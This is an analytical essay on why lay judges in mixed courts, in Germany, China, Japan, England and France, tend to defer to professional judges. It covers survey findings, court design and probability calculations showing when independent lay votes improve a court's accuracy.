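Machura's survey of 301 lay judges in German administrative courts comes closest to such a test. Lay judges there usually cannot outvote the professionals, even together, so they have to convince at least one of them to win.

The respondents came from Hesse in the west and Saxony-Anhalt in the east. East Germany had no separate administrative courts, and after reunification most of the professional judges in Saxony-Anhalt came from the west. Only the lay judges there had lived under the old system and its legal practices.

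Far more lay judges had voiced a different opinion than had got one accepted. About half thought that at least some cases during their service would have ended differently without lay judges, compared with more than 70% of those in the criminal courts of Bochum and Frankfurt.

Some of the factors linked to success have already come up. The fuller list comes from a statistical analysis in which Machura considered several possible influences together:

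| More success with a different opinion | No significant difference |
|---|---|
| Had read at least part of the case file | Years of service |
| Had enough opportunity from the presiding judge to speak | Formal education |
| Felt accepted by the professional judges | Gender |
| Voiced different opinions more often | |
| Found that the court's decisions usually matched their expectations | |
| Were younger | |

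Success was also significantly less common in two of the courts.

As expected, people who objected more often also succeeded more often, because they had more chances. The analysis took the frequency of objections into account, so lay judges who had read the file apparently did better for some reason other than objecting more.

The results for education and age do not fit status characteristics theory well. If education brings influence, graduates should have been more successful, and so should older people, since they often have higher standing than younger ones.

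The result for education is only weak evidence against the theory. If a lay judge has a degree, education no longer separates them from the professional judge, so they move from the table's third row to its second. Their chance of holding out rises from 50% to 56%, or from 57% to 60% with the lower value of q. A survey of 301 people who gave rough answers about their own success could easily miss a difference that small. The age result is harder to explain. Younger lay judges may have been more confident or better prepared in ways the survey did not measure.

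Lay judges seem to give way both because they know less and because of how professional judges treat them. Reading the file gives a lay judge material for an argument, while time to speak and acceptance depend on the professionals. Lack of knowledge alone would not obviously explain why feeling accepted makes a difference even after accounting for whether lay judges have read the file.

The survey measured all this through the lay judges' own accounts, and nobody assigned files or friendly judges at random. Conscientious people may be more likely both to read the file and to argue well. Finding out how much difference the reading itself makes would require an experiment, or a court that gave files to some panels and not others.

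### The judge has read the file

The presiding judge in a German criminal trial forms a theory of the case from the file and tests it in the hearing. The Schöffen usually start with only a short introduction in the judge's chambers. According to Machura, the introduction ranges from a neutral outline to a few unhelpful words or an attempt to influence them, and some judges explain nothing.

The difference matters most early in the trial. Schöffen generally work out what a case is about eventually, but by then the witnesses may have left. Suppose the file contains a witness's first statement to the police, which says the attacker wore a red jacket. In court, the witness says it was blue. The presiding judge can ask about the change immediately. A Schöffe who has not seen the statement does not know to ask, and in the deliberation has to take the judge's word for how important the change is.

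Administrative courts let lay judges read the files, and many do. In Machura's survey, 23% had read the file before the hearing, 28% during it, and 10% both times. Lay judges in commercial courts, who also have access to the files, take an active part in hearings and deliberations, according to a handbook that Machura cites. But they are experienced business people, so access to the files may not be the main reason they take an active part.

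Lay judges in the criminal courts still do not have full access to the case file, although higher courts have ruled in favour of access and the leading legal commentary supports it. Opponents worry that the file will prejudice lay judges, because much of it comes from the police and prosecutors. Experiments by the legal scholar Bernd Schünemann offer some support for this concern, as professional judges in them tended to follow the prosecutor's opinion.

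If files have this effect, withholding them protects the two Schöffen from a bias that the professional judge may already have, though they may still adopt it by following the judge. Reading the file could make the Schöffen's objections more effective, but it might also lead them to the judge's conclusion before the trial starts, so that they disagree less often.

### The judge runs the hearing and the discussion

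The presiding judge decides who speaks and when. Lay judges have a right to ask questions, but the presiding judge can invite them to do so in a discouraging way, for example by turning to the Schöffen after an hour of questioning and saying "no further questions, I take it?" *Relations between Lay and Professional Judges in Germany* (2007), a law teacher's blog post about Machura's research, identifies this kind of invitation as one way professional judges keep control.

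In 1972 the sociologist Ekkehard Klausa published a study of professional and lay judges in several branches of the German courts. He concluded that lay judges could make a positive contribution only if the professionals accepted them as partners. He found that an authoritarian presiding judge silenced everybody, including the junior professional judges, whose careers depended on the presiding judge.

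A lack of legal knowledge cannot explain the junior judges' silence, because they have had the same legal education as the presiding judge. Something about the presiding judge's position or manner must be discouraging them from speaking, and lay judges probably feel the same pressure, although they have no career to protect.

Some of the other evidence is anecdotal. Machura cites an account of presiding judges who took an additional question as an insult because it implied they had overlooked something important. Others have reportedly invented reasons to postpone a case when they did not think they could work with the lay judges assigned for the day. These are extreme cases, and nobody knows how common they are.

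Most lay judges describe much friendlier treatment. In Machura's administrative survey, 71% felt that the presiding judge had treated them very fairly on their most recent day in court. But only 47% said the professional judges had been very fair over their whole period of service. Many had evidently been treated less fairly on other days.

A courteous judge can also have a lot of control. In the administrative courts, the professional judges hold a preliminary meeting and then explain the case to the lay judges on the day of the hearing. By then the three professionals may already have settled on a view, and three votes are enough to decide the case. Longer briefings at least let lay judges ask about the case and suggest questions for the hearing, according to interviews Maira Baderschneider conducted for a doctoral thesis published in 2010.

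Machura's survey found a link between time to speak and success, which supports Klausa's conclusion. But people who won an argument may remember the discussion as more open than people who lost one.

### The judge knows the usual sentence

When a panel chooses a sentence, a lay judge may feel strongly that a crime was serious but have little idea whether it warrants eight months or eighteen. The professional judge can say what courts normally impose. In the Austrian study described earlier, professional judges used this knowledge to persuade dissenting lay judges.

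The usual sentence for a crime is persuasive because objecting to it looks unfair as well as mistaken. A lay judge who wants a milder punishment has to explain why this burglar should be treated better than the last one, while the professional judge need only point to consistency.

Machura suggests that lay judges may rely less on what the professional judge tells them as they gain experience. A Schöffe who has sat in dozens of cases has some idea of what the court imposes for a common offence. In Gothenburg, the least experienced lay judges changed their votes most in response to colleagues.

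Years of service made no difference in the survey of administrative courts, but those courts do not sentence anyone, so the result hardly tests the idea. Experience could also teach a lay judge when to doubt the professional, or lead them to see the court's usual sentences as the only reasonable ones.

### Winning the vote may not be enough

A presiding judge who is about to be outvoted can warn the lay judges that a court of appeal will see the case differently. Machura, citing the legal sociologist Gerhard Struck, calls this a powerful argument. Lay judges who believe the warning would expect outvoting the judge to lead only to a second trial, with more delay for the victim and more costs for everyone. They can then give way without changing their minds about the case.

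A professional judge's warning that a decision would not survive an appeal may be honest and useful, since professional judges know much better than lay judges which decisions do. But the warning is difficult to check, and in Germany it deserves some scepticism in the common situation where the judges disagree about whether a witness was believable or how severe a sentence should be. An appeal from the court of one professional judge and two Schöffen (lay judges) goes to a regional court chamber with the same composition, and the lay judges there may well see the matter the way the first two did.

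The presiding judge's control of the written reasons can make the warning come true. Outvoted judges have reportedly sabotaged judgments, as noted in the opening section. Even a well-meaning judge may find it hard to write a convincing defence of a decision he or she thinks is wrong. Legal writers have proposed that Schöffen sign the final text, or that the panel write down and sign its main reasons right after deliberating.

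There is less evidence for these two causes than for the others. The reports show that both have happened, but nobody has counted how often judges mention an appeal or write deliberately weak reasons, or surveyed lay judges on whether the prospect of either made them give way. Deliberately weak reasons probably affect few decisions directly, since lay judges rarely outvote the presiding judge. The warning about appeals could matter more, because a judge can use it in any disagreement.

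### Are some lay judges simply deferential?

Personality could also explain why lay judges give way. Machura examined this using the idea of power distance, which comes from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. People with a high power distance orientation readily accept that those in authority should decide, while people with a low one expect to have a say. A mixed court would presumably work best with lay judges who expect to have a say.

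In Frankfurt, Schöffen with a high orientation took part in deliberations less often. They were also more satisfied with their earlier service and slightly more likely to say they worked well with the presiding judge. Someone who does not expect to influence a decision has less cause for disappointment, which is another reason to be careful with surveys that find lay judges content.

Power distance made no significant difference to anything measured in Bochum, and Machura concluded that it was not a key factor overall. In the administrative courts, deferential lay judges voiced a different opinion less often, and East Germans were more inclined to be deferential. Yet Machura's *Lay Assessors of German Administrative Courts* (2007) found that East and West German lay judges reported much the same level of participation in deliberations. If personality had a large effect, the difference in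 deference between the two groups should have produced a clearer difference in participation.

Most of the lay judges in the criminal survey were not strongly oriented toward authority. Many German lay judges apply for the office, and people who prefer to leave decisions to the authorities may be less likely to do so. This would make an effect of personality harder to detect among those who serve, and a study in a country that drafted lay judges at random might find a stronger one.

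Still, the German results suggest that a lay judge's situation matters more than their character. Whether they had read the file and had time to speak was related to their success, while their general respect for authority had weak and inconsistent effects.

A lay judge may also give way for reasons that have little to do with the professional's authority, such as wanting the decision to be unanimous (dissent aversion).

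### Law and fact

Lay judges have most reason to defer on questions of law. Baderschneider interviewed 24 professional and lay judges from administrative courts, as well as lawyers, and found that lay judges did not vote against the law once the professionals had explained that it was unequivocal. The interviews turned up no formal votes, so the finding is about what lay judges accept in discussion. With so few interviews, there may well be exceptions elsewhere. Some of the Swedish lay judges Jokkala interviewed had knowingly departed from the statute book.

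When lay judges go along with an unequivocal rule, such as a one-month deadline for challenging a decision, this can be informed deference rather than deference to rank. But the professional judge usually decides whether the law is unequivocal. Suppose an authority refuses a building permit because a house with a flat roof would not fit in with its surroundings. A lay judge who lives in the area may think that it would. The presiding judge replies that the courts settled long ago what "fit in" means. The lay judge cannot easily tell whether this is right. If it is, the lay judge's view of the street is irrelevant. If the earlier cases leave room for judgement, the presiding judge has turned a question the lay judge could help to answer into one that only a lawyer can.

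Lay judges have less reason to give way on questions of fact. The experienced German judge quoted in the opening section thought Schöffen were no worse than professionals at working out what had happened. The burden of proof assumption implies that lay judges will often defer anyway, because a person who is plainly better at law will also seem better at judging witnesses, unless somebody points out that these are different skills. None of the German surveys asked about law and fact separately, so they cannot show how often this happens.

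Some lay judges have a skill that the case requires, and the theory predicts that this will more than make up for the professional judge's rank. If the professional judge has only the advantages of occupation and education, the skilled lay judge would hold out about 80% of the time and the professional judge about 46%, using the higher value of q. Machura reports that professional judges tend to respect expert lay judges, such as those in youth and commercial courts, more than other lay judges. But a lay judge's skill has this effect only if the panel regards the question as one for the expert. A study of German labour courts in the 1980s found that even lay judges with experience of working life sometimes saw the professional judge as the superior expert.

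## Which court designs give lay members more influence?

Lay judges have the most influence where they clearly outnumber the professionals, but even a large lay majority often follows the professional judge. Their influence could also depend on who gives an opinion first, whether they deliberate without a professional judge present, and whether they serve because of their expertise. The evidence is strongest for the effect of numbers. Much of the other evidence comes from single courts or from comparisons between countries that differ in many ways.

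### Lay majorities and minorities

Machura considers it proven that lay judges' influence depends partly on whether they outnumber the professionals. In his view, they need a clear majority to have the most influence, and when they are in the minority, their participation is a "mere formality". Professional judges who have worked together for years can override them, and in practice decide the case among themselves.

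This fits the German administrative courts, where three professionals can often outvote two lay judges. It fits the full chambers of the regional criminal courts less well, because the two lay judges (Schöffen) there also sit with three professionals but can block a conviction by voting together.

Some lawyers and judges act as if the ratio of lay to professional judges matters. In the German local court, the prosecutor can ask for a second professional judge, which leaves the two lay judges (Schöffen) without a majority. Machura reports that people sometimes say prosecutors do this because they fear the Schöffen's influence. *Double Whammy* (2016), Xin He's study of lay judges in China, called assessors, describes a court in Hainan province that put only one assessor on each panel so that the judges would keep their majority. Neither precaution would make sense if lay judges always voted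 with the professional.

A lay majority is not enough to give lay members much influence. The two lay judges on the usual Hungarian panel could outvote the professional, but most professional judges there said lay opinions counted for little. In Córdoba, eight citizens sit with three judges and almost never outvote them.

Norway and Japan also have large lay majorities. In 2018, Norway replaced the jury in serious criminal appeals with a panel of two professional judges and five lay judges. Japan's mixed court has three judges and six citizens. A conviction requires a majority that includes at least one judge, so the six citizens cannot convict on their own, but any five of them can prevent a conviction.

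A larger lay group is not always harder for the professionals to win over. Suppose all the lay members want to acquit and all the professionals want to convict. In the German court of three, the judge has to persuade one of the two Schöffen, while in Japan the judges have to persuade two of the six citizens. The table shows how often the lay members would secure an acquittal if each decided independently whether to hold out or give way.

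| Chance that each lay member holds out | Acquittal in Germany (both of 2 must hold out) | Acquittal in Japan (at least 5 of 6 must hold out) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 11% |
| 70% | 49% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 89% |

The Japanese panel protects the lay view better only if each citizen already holds it fairly firmly. Otherwise, having more people to persuade helps the judges. Real citizens do not decide independently, and six who agree may give one another more confidence than two would. But Japanese citizens serve for only one trial, so they cannot gain the experience that a German Schöffe builds over five years. Xin He, relying on earlier research, groups Japan with Germany as countries where professional judges dominate the mixed court.

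### Who speaks first

The rule that German Schöffen vote before the professional judges probably makes little difference, since panels rarely take a formal vote. Machura mentions that some presiding judges routinely apply the rule, but gives no evidence on whether their panels reach different decisions.

The order of speaking probably matters more. In Croatia, the professional judge typically opened the deliberation by summing up the evidence. Some of the Swedish lay judges Jokkala interviewed waited for the judge's proposal before pressing their own view.

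Letting a lay judge speak first may not give lay members more influence if the professional judge can reply immediately. Xin He cites research on a court in Sichuan where the judge often asked one of the two assessors for an opinion first. If that assessor disagreed with the judge, the judge quickly gave his own opinion before the second assessor spoke. On a panel of three, a judge who disagrees with one assessor needs only the other's vote for a majority.

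In a 1991 case, the head of a Chinese tribunal and two assessors from a cotton factory were deciding a dispute about transporting coal. The head asked the court clerk, a junior member of staff who had no vote, to speak first, and then contradicted her. One of the assessors said he agreed with the clerk. The clerk told Xin He that everyone in the room was shocked, and that after the assessor left, the head wondered aloud whether the assessor was out of his mind. The decision still followed the head's opinion.

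Hearing someone from the court disagree with the tribunal head may have made it easier for the assessor to disagree too. But this is one incident, which the clerk recalled two decades later.

A stricter rule would require every member to write down a provisional verdict before anyone speaks. Lay judges could still change their minds, but the panel would know if they did.

### Deliberating without a judge

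Jurors in the traditional system deliberate without a judge, so a judge can influence them only in the courtroom. This may help explain why American juries disagree with judges more often than German lay judges do, although the two kinds of court also hear different cases.

In England and Wales, lay magistrates usually decide less serious criminal cases in small groups, while professional district judges hear similar cases alone. Hans and colleagues cite research from 1990 showing that the lay magistrates tended to give milder punishments, mainly because they paid more attention to the individual offender and less to controlling crime. Lay people who decide without a professional seem to bring a different outlook to sentencing, even when they are experienced. But magistrates now receive more training than they did then, which may have made them more like professional judges.

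Jurors deliberate without judges, but they usually decide fewer questions than Schöffen do. Jury trials are also slow and expensive, and most American defendants never have one. Machura argues that mixed courts partly make up for the professionals' influence by being cheaper, which lets lay people take part in many more cases. A country could therefore give lay members a lot of influence in a few trials or modest influence in many.

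In 2018, Norway replaced separate deliberation with a mixed panel that has a large lay majority. Lay people should have kept much of their influence over appeals if numbers matter most, but lost a good deal of it if a judge's presence matters most. A change in the acquittal rate alone would not show which matters more, because the reform also changed the size of the deciding group.

### Lay judges with expertise

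German professional judges tend to respect expert lay judges more than other lay judges, and even some opponents of lay participation approve of the experts. Machura thinks the experts would be much harder to abolish than the ordinary lay judges in the criminal and administrative courts.

Expert lay judges may be respected without having much influence, however, and the studies Machura cites do not show how often they win an argument with the professional judge. The design of the labour courts may even reduce lay influence, because half of their lay judges come from the employers' side and half from the workers' side. If a panel has one of each and they disagree along those lines, the professional judge's vote decides the case. Two business people in a commercial court have no such reason to disagree.

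Who selects the experts may also matter. In Norway, professional judges can appoint expert lay judges for complicated economic crime cases. The professional judges may choose someone who knows far more about accounting than they do, but they can also avoid people they find difficult.

In July 2025, Sir Brian Leveson's Independent Review of the Criminal Courts discussed a similar panel for serious fraud cases in England, made up of one judge and two people with commercial and financial experience. The experts would help decide the facts but could not question witnesses or rule on what evidence to admit. The review considered the panel workable, and two earlier reviews had preferred it, but Leveson recommended a judge sitting alone, partly because of the cost of recruiting, training and paying the experts.

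The proposal would have let the experts vote where their knowledge was most useful, but would have barred them from using it to question witnesses. The review also expected the judge to "direct and lead deliberations". An accountant on the panel might understand a suspicious transaction better than the judge and still have little control over how the panel discusses it.

### China's "lackeys"

Xin He's study shows that formal powers can give lay judges little influence. Chinese law gave assessors the same rights as judges and had panels decide cases by majority vote. In 2012, Xin He spent a month at a district court in Shaanxi province, in western China, interviewing 11 assessors, 8 judges and the official who managed the assessors. To see whether the court was unusual, Xin He also telephoned judges in 11 other parts of the country and compared the results with Chinese research.

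Xin He concluded that the assessors were little more than "lackeys". The original plan was to observe deliberations, but few took place. Assessors sat through the hearing and later signed minutes of a discussion that had usually not happened, sometimes after the court had announced its judgment. In these minutes, which a clerk had prepared, the word most often attributed to an assessor was "agreed".

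One assessor, a retired man, had taken part in more than 250 cases and could remember two in which a judge had followed his advice. In one, a taxi driver had hit a beggar and fled. She later turned herself in and paid for the beggar's treatment, but he died. Her husband was divorcing her and had sent their baby to her parents. The assessor argued for a suspended sentence, and the judge agreed and asked him to persuade the prosecutor. Xin He points out that the suggestion also suited the judge, because the court could have had to deal with the baby if the mother went to prison.

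Even outvoting the judge did not guarantee a different result. In a dispute over an apartment, two assessors complained to the judge's superior, obtained a proper deliberation and won the vote. One of them was a friend of the defendant, so the vote is not a good example of independent judgement. Some days later, the judge told the other assessor that "the court leader" disagreed. Both assessors signed the minutes and learned from the parties that the judge's view had prevailed.

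The court also controlled who served. The law required random selection, but staff called people who were available and cooperative. In 2011, the busiest of the court's 42 assessors sat in 139 cases and the least busy in 4. One woman would work only with judges who explained their decisions to her. She said only two did, and that the court called her less often as a result. A German court that assigns Schöffen to sitting days by lot has much less opportunity to reward agreement this way.

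Xin He explains the role of lay members in different countries with two variables:

| | Lay members decide separately | Lay members decide with professional judges |
|---|---|---|
| **Democratic government** | Important role, as in most common-law juries | Limited role, as in Germany and Japan |
| **Authoritarian government** | Role cut back by other means, as in Russian juries after 2001 | Marginal role, as in China and the Soviet Union |

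The political system matters in this account because it controls the judges. Chinese judges could be fined or given a bad mark on their record for deciding a case wrongly, and superiors also assessed them on how many of their decisions the parties appealed. Assessors faced no such consequences, so judges had good reason not to share decisions for which only they would answer. Separate deliberation does not solve this problem, since a government can limit which cases juries hear, keep evidence from them or have higher courts overturn their verdicts, as happened in Russia.

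Judges and assessors at the Shaanxi court gave much the same account in interviews, which strongly supports the description of the court. The explanation is less certain. Money also played a part, because the court paid assessors only 35 yuan a case and did not want to pay for a second visit to deliberate. Courts in some richer provinces held formal deliberations more often, and their assessors dissented more, even though the government was the same. But these courts still kept control, for example by choosing which cases had a lay majority. The president of a court in Guangdong said it used panels with four or more assessors in fewer than 10 of its more than 10,000 cases a year, to pacify difficult litigants.

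Evidence from Hungary gives some independent support for the political variable. Hungarian lay judges reported voicing disagreement more often in 2015 and 2016 than under one-party rule, although the design of the courts had hardly changed. Evidence from Sweden is harder to reconcile with the table, because the Gothenburg study found that individual lay judges in a mixed court could make a substantial difference to certain verdicts.

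China announced reforms after 2014 that included selecting lay assessors at random and restricting them to questions of fact. Xin He doubted that courts would apply the reforms as intended. The 2012 interviews predate the reforms, so they are not evidence of how the reforms have worked.

### England's proposed judge and two magistrates

To reduce a large backlog, Leveson's review also proposed a mixed court for ordinary criminal cases in England and Wales. A judge and two lay magistrates would replace the jury in many Crown Court trials, generally those with a likely sentence of three years or less. The review estimated that the new court would need about 33,000 days to hear trials that would take 38,000 days with a jury.

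The panel would have resembled the German court of one judge and two Schöffen, with some differences that favour the magistrates. They would already have decided cases without a judge, and would see the witness statements in advance. Each would have an equal vote on the verdict, so the two could outvote the judge. But they would have to accept the judge's rulings on law, and the judge would give the reasons for the verdict.

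Magistrates seemed to want a full role. In a survey for the review, 84% of respondents were very willing to sit with a Crown Court judge if they took part in all decisions, compared with 48% if they decided only the verdict. The survey was completed by 27% of magistrates, and the keenest were probably more likely to respond.

The government instead proposed a bill under which a judge would try these cases alone. In Hansard's *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2026), the record of a committee sitting in April, the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, argued that such trials would be just as fair and save substantial time. The Magistrates' Association, in *we comment on media reports about jury trials*, supported a new type of court but wanted two magistrates in it, so that ordinary people would help decide both the verdict and the sentence.

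This argument assumes that magistrates would have real influence beside a judge. The Criminal Bar Association (2025), which represents criminal barristers, argued instead that a panel of magistrates and judges would concentrate the prejudices that a jury dilutes, because magistrates and judges are less diverse than jurors. In its survey, 58.8% of respondents were extremely concerned about the panel's lack of diversity. If the judge was prejudiced, deferential magistrates would make this problem worse by failing to correct the judge, but if the magistrates were prejudiced, they would be more dangerous if they acted independently.

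On 4 October 2026, the Ministry of Justice announced in *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster as Justice Secretary sets out* (2026) that it was dropping most of the judge-only trials and keeping them for long, technical fraud and financial cases. It did not revive Leveson's panel of a judge and two magistrates. The bill reached the report stage in the House of Lords in November, and a summary by the legal reform charity JUSTICE does not list such a panel among the bill's measures.

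The bill would, however, let ministers raise the maximum sentence in magistrates' courts from 12 months to 18 or 24. More cases would then stay in those courts, many of them heard by lay magistrates without a professional judge. This could give lay people more influence even without the mixed court, though defendants would also lose the right to insist on a jury.

### Features that change together

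It is difficult to say how much any one feature contributes, because courts that differ in one usually differ in several.

| Court | Lay to professional members | Other features that could affect lay influence |
|---|---|---|
| German local criminal court | Usually 2 to 1 | Five-year term, usually no access to the file |
| German administrative court | Often 2 to 3 | Access to the file, professionals meet beforehand |
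| Japanese mixed court | 6 to 3 | Service for one trial only |
| Chinese court in Xin He's study | Usually 2 to 1 in 2012 | Court chooses the assessors, little or no deliberation |
| English proposal | 2 to 1 | Experienced magistrates, access to statements, judge rules on law |

If the English panel had been more independent than the German one, the reason could have been the magistrates' experience, the documents or something else about English courts.

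Comparisons within one country are more informative than comparisons between countries. Since 2016, Belgian judges have joined the jurors' deliberation on guilt without a vote. Comparing verdicts from before and after the change could show how much judges influence jurors through argument and status alone, provided that similar cases came to trial in both periods. German local courts sometimes add a second professional judge, so researchers could compare panels with one and two professional judges under otherwise similar rules. But prosecutors request the second judge in particular cases, so a fair test would have to add one at random.

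Researchers could also study deference in England without a new court being created. Magistrates already sit with a professional judge in the Crown Court to hear appeals from magistrates' courts, and they can outvote the judge. Researchers could record the members' initial opinions in these appeals, if the courts allowed it.

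## Is it a fault if lay members follow the judge?

A lay judge may be sensible to follow the professional judge, who knows more law, has seen far more cases, and may be right more often. But two lay judges who vote independently can make a court more accurate even if each is less accurate than the professional, and lay judges who always follow the professional never correct a mistake. Accuracy is also only one reason for having lay judges, and some of the other reasons do not require them to disagree.

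### Can two weaker votes improve on the judge's?

The mathematics comes from the 1785 jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician. It concerns a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. If all members have the same better-than-even chance of being right and their errors are independent, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives the example of members who are each right 80% of the time. With thirteen such members, the majority is right more than 99% of the time.

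A mixed court is much smaller, and its members are not equally skilled. Suppose the judge is right about guilt in 80% of cases, two lay judges are each right in 70%, and all three vote independently. As in the German court of three, two votes decide the verdict. The lay judges then change the result only when they both disagree with the judge:

- In 9.8% of cases the judge is wrong and both lay judges are right (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7), so they correct a mistake.
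- In 7.2% of cases the judge is right and both lay judges are wrong (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3), so they cause one.

The court is therefore right in 82.6% of cases, slightly more often than the judge alone. If each lay judge were right only 60% of the time, they would correct the judge's error in 7.2% of cases but outvote a correct judge in 12.8%, so the court would be right in 74.4%. Lay judges improve the court's accuracy only if each is right more than two-thirds of the time. If both copy the judge, the court is right 80% of the time, the same as the judge alone. On a panel of three, one copier is enough to have this effect, because the judge then always has two votes.

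The two-thirds figure follows from a rule for weighting votes that Grofman and colleagues describe. To be right as often as possible, a group should give each member a weight equal to the logarithm of that person's odds of being right. The judge's odds are 4 to 1, and a lay judge who is right two-thirds of the time has odds of 2 to 1. Since log 2 + log 2 = log 4, two such lay judges together should get the same weight as the judge. If the judge were right 90% of the time, two lay judges would each have to be right 75% of the time to match the judge's weight.

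*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) points out that this rule is the best one only if the group knows how accurate its members are. Nobody knows this for real courts, and studies of agreement do not help much. In Kalven and Zeisel's study of American trials, judge and jury agreed on 78% of verdicts (Hans 2012, *What Difference Does a Jury Make?*), but the comparison cannot show which was right when they disagreed.

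Whether it is a fault probably depends on whether the question is one of law or fact. Few lay judges could interpret an unfamiliar statute correctly two-thirds of the time without help, so they usually do well to follow the judge on points of law. They may be as good as the judge at deciding facts. If all three members were right about the facts 80% of the time and voted independently, the majority would be right in 89.6% of cases. If the lay members copied the judge instead, the court's error rate would nearly double, from 10.4% to 20%.

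Copying can reduce accuracy more in a larger group. Futility Closet's *jury duty* (2013) retells a puzzle by the mathematician Gábor Székely about five jurors. The best is wrong 5% of the time, three are each wrong 10% of the time and the worst is wrong 20% of the time. If they vote independently, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time. That rises to 1.5% if the worst juror copies the best, and to 5% if all the others do.

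### What the average hides

A judge who is wrong in 20% of cases may make mistakes at random or keep making the same one. Hans attributes repeated mistakes to experience with many similar cases, which may lead judges to become jaded, habitually favour one side, or jump to a conclusion because the facts resemble those of an earlier case.

Suppose a judge never believes an alibi from a defendant's relative, and such an alibi is true in 200 of 1,000 cases. The judge gets those 200 wrong and the other 800 right.

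| Invented example | Errors in the 200 alibi cases | Errors in the other 800 cases | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lay judges copy the judge | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Independent lay judges, each right 70% of the time | 102 | 72 | 174 |
| Independent lay judges, each right 60% of the time | 128 | 128 | 256 |

Lay judges who are right 70% of the time correct the verdict in 49% of the alibi cases, while those who copy the judge never do. The less accurate pair makes the court worse overall, but still saves 72 innocent people whom the judge would have convicted. Some people might prefer that court even though it makes more mistakes, because its mistakes do not all harm the same group.

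The calculation also gives wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equal weight. In Kalven and Zeisel's study, the jury acquitted a defendant the judge would have convicted in 19% of trials, and the reverse happened in 3%. If lay judges in mixed courts initially lean the same way, following the professional judge will lead to more convictions of both guilty and innocent people. Someone who thinks convicting the innocent is much worse than acquitting the guilty could reasonably accept some loss of overall accuracy to convict fewer innocent people.

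### When everyone makes the same mistake

So far we have assumed that the three members err independently, which is unrealistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even people who never influence each other tend to make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence. For example, a witness who lies convincingly may fool all three members.

The court's accuracy in the example depends on how many errors its members share. Suppose the judge is still right 80% of the time and each lay judge 70%, but the evidence misleads all three in 10% of cases. If their other errors are independent, the court's accuracy falls from 82.6% to 82.1%. If the evidence misleads all three in 20% of cases, those cases account for all of the judge's errors. The lay judges can then change the outcome only by outvoting the judge when the judge is right, and the court's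 accuracy falls to 78.8%.

Lay judges may also share errors with each other but not with the judge. In the extreme case they always agree, so they decide every verdict, and the court is right only 70% of the time.

Discussion makes the members' opinions less independent, but it usually makes each member better informed. Deference can also make each member more likely to be right. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, gives an example in which two voters who are right 55% of the time improve to 60% by partly following a leader who is right 80% of the time. Their errors remain independent of each other, so the group becomes more accurate too. Unlike a presiding judge, the leader has no vote, so the result does not apply directly to a mixed court.

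For a mixed court, it matters whether lay judges give way more readily when the judge is right. Lay judges who defer to rank give way just as readily when the judge is wrong. Suppose a judge who is right 80% of the time sits with two lay judges who are each right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and the court decides by majority. If lay judges who disagree with the judge give way 60% of the time, whether the judge is right or wrong, the court is right 80.4% of the time, barely more than the judge alone.

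Informed deference should work better, because sound reasons are usually more convincing than unsound ones. If the lay judges give way 80% of the time when the professional judge is right and 40% when the judge is wrong, the court is right 83.2% of the time, which is more often than if they never gave way. Even lay judges who would be right only 60% of the time on their own would raise the court's accuracy to 82.1%.

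These rates are invented. Nobody has measured how much more persuasive judges are when they are right than when they are wrong, and a skilled judge can present a weak argument convincingly.

### Is there a right sentence?

All these calculations depend on there being a correct answer. On guilt there usually is one, because the defendant either did or did not do what the prosecutor alleges, even if the evidence cannot settle it. It is much less clear that there is a correct sentence. The law may allow anything from six months to five years for a burglary, and no further fact about the burglary makes 14 months right and 16 months wrong.

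The jury theorem does not determine how to define the right sentence. If it is the sentence courts usually impose, professional judges would be right far more often than lay judges, who should nearly always follow them. If it is the sentence that well-informed members of the public would consider fair, lay judges might be the better guide, and by deferring they would withhold information the court needs.

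If there is a right sentence, the German rule of taking the middle of three proposals protects the defendant against one unusually harsh or lenient member. But the rule gives no protection if the lay judges wait for the judge's figure and repeat it.

### Purposes other than accuracy

Lay judges can make the professional judge explain the case in plain words, and this benefit largely remains when they defer. A lay judge who expects to agree may still need to understand what he or she is agreeing to. The professional can skip the explanation only if the lay judges accept an opinion without reasons.

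Mixed courts can keep their legitimacy too, at least for a while, when lay judges defer. Hans notes that people may find a decision less credible when only legal professionals made it, even if lay judges would have reached the same one. Lay participation can also protect judges from some of the criticism when they make an unpopular decision. In Córdoba, where the citizens almost never outvote the judges, trust in the legal system rose modestly after the mixed courts began. In Japan, the conviction rate has stayed at 98% or more since citizens joined the courts in 2009, but Hans and colleagues report that some citizens became more active in public affairs after serving.

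But if people trust a court because they think its lay members influence its decisions, and those members simply follow the judge, that trust rests on a misunderstanding. It may not last once the public learns how the court works.

When lay judges defer to the professional judge, community values do not affect the decision. A lay judge can bring a different view of what counts as a reasonable fear or a serious insult, but it has no effect unless he or she expresses it and the others take it into account. This is why Hans and colleagues call the modest role of lay judges on mixed courts "disturbing".

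### A French test of mere presence

Lay judges might also restrain a professional simply by being in the room, as Rönnau believes. A French experiment provides some evidence.

From January 2012, courts in the Dijon and Toulouse regions added two citizens to panels of three professional judges for certain offences. Officials chose these citizen assessors from the electoral rolls, partly by lot, and gave them about a day of training. Most sat for a few days a year. President Nicolas Sarkozy had presented the reform as a response to the public's wish for greater severity.

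Salvat and Boccon-Gibod, senior prosecutors at France's highest court for criminal cases, reviewed the first year for the justice minister in *Rapport sur l'expérimentation des citoyens assesseurs* (2013). By then the courts had decided about 1,000 cases with assessors. They concluded that the assessors had not changed the pattern of decisions. They found no sign of harsher sentences, and in some places people thought the assessors' sympathy for defendants had made the courts slightly more lenient. The assessors tended to leave the choice of sentence to the judges, who alone knew what sentences were usual.

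Nearly all the assessors the auditors met came away with a better opinion of the courts, but this improvement did not spread to other people. Defendants' lawyers said their clients seemed indifferent. Most of the lawyers and court reporters thought the reform was an expensive way to give a few people a civics lesson. Germany may have a similar problem, since Machura reports that many lay judges there are reluctant to talk about their experience in court.

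Salvat and Boccon-Gibod objected mainly that the assessors depended too heavily on the professionals to decide freely. They did not think this applied to jurors in the most serious trials, who hear all the evidence in person, have more time to reflect and have real voting power.

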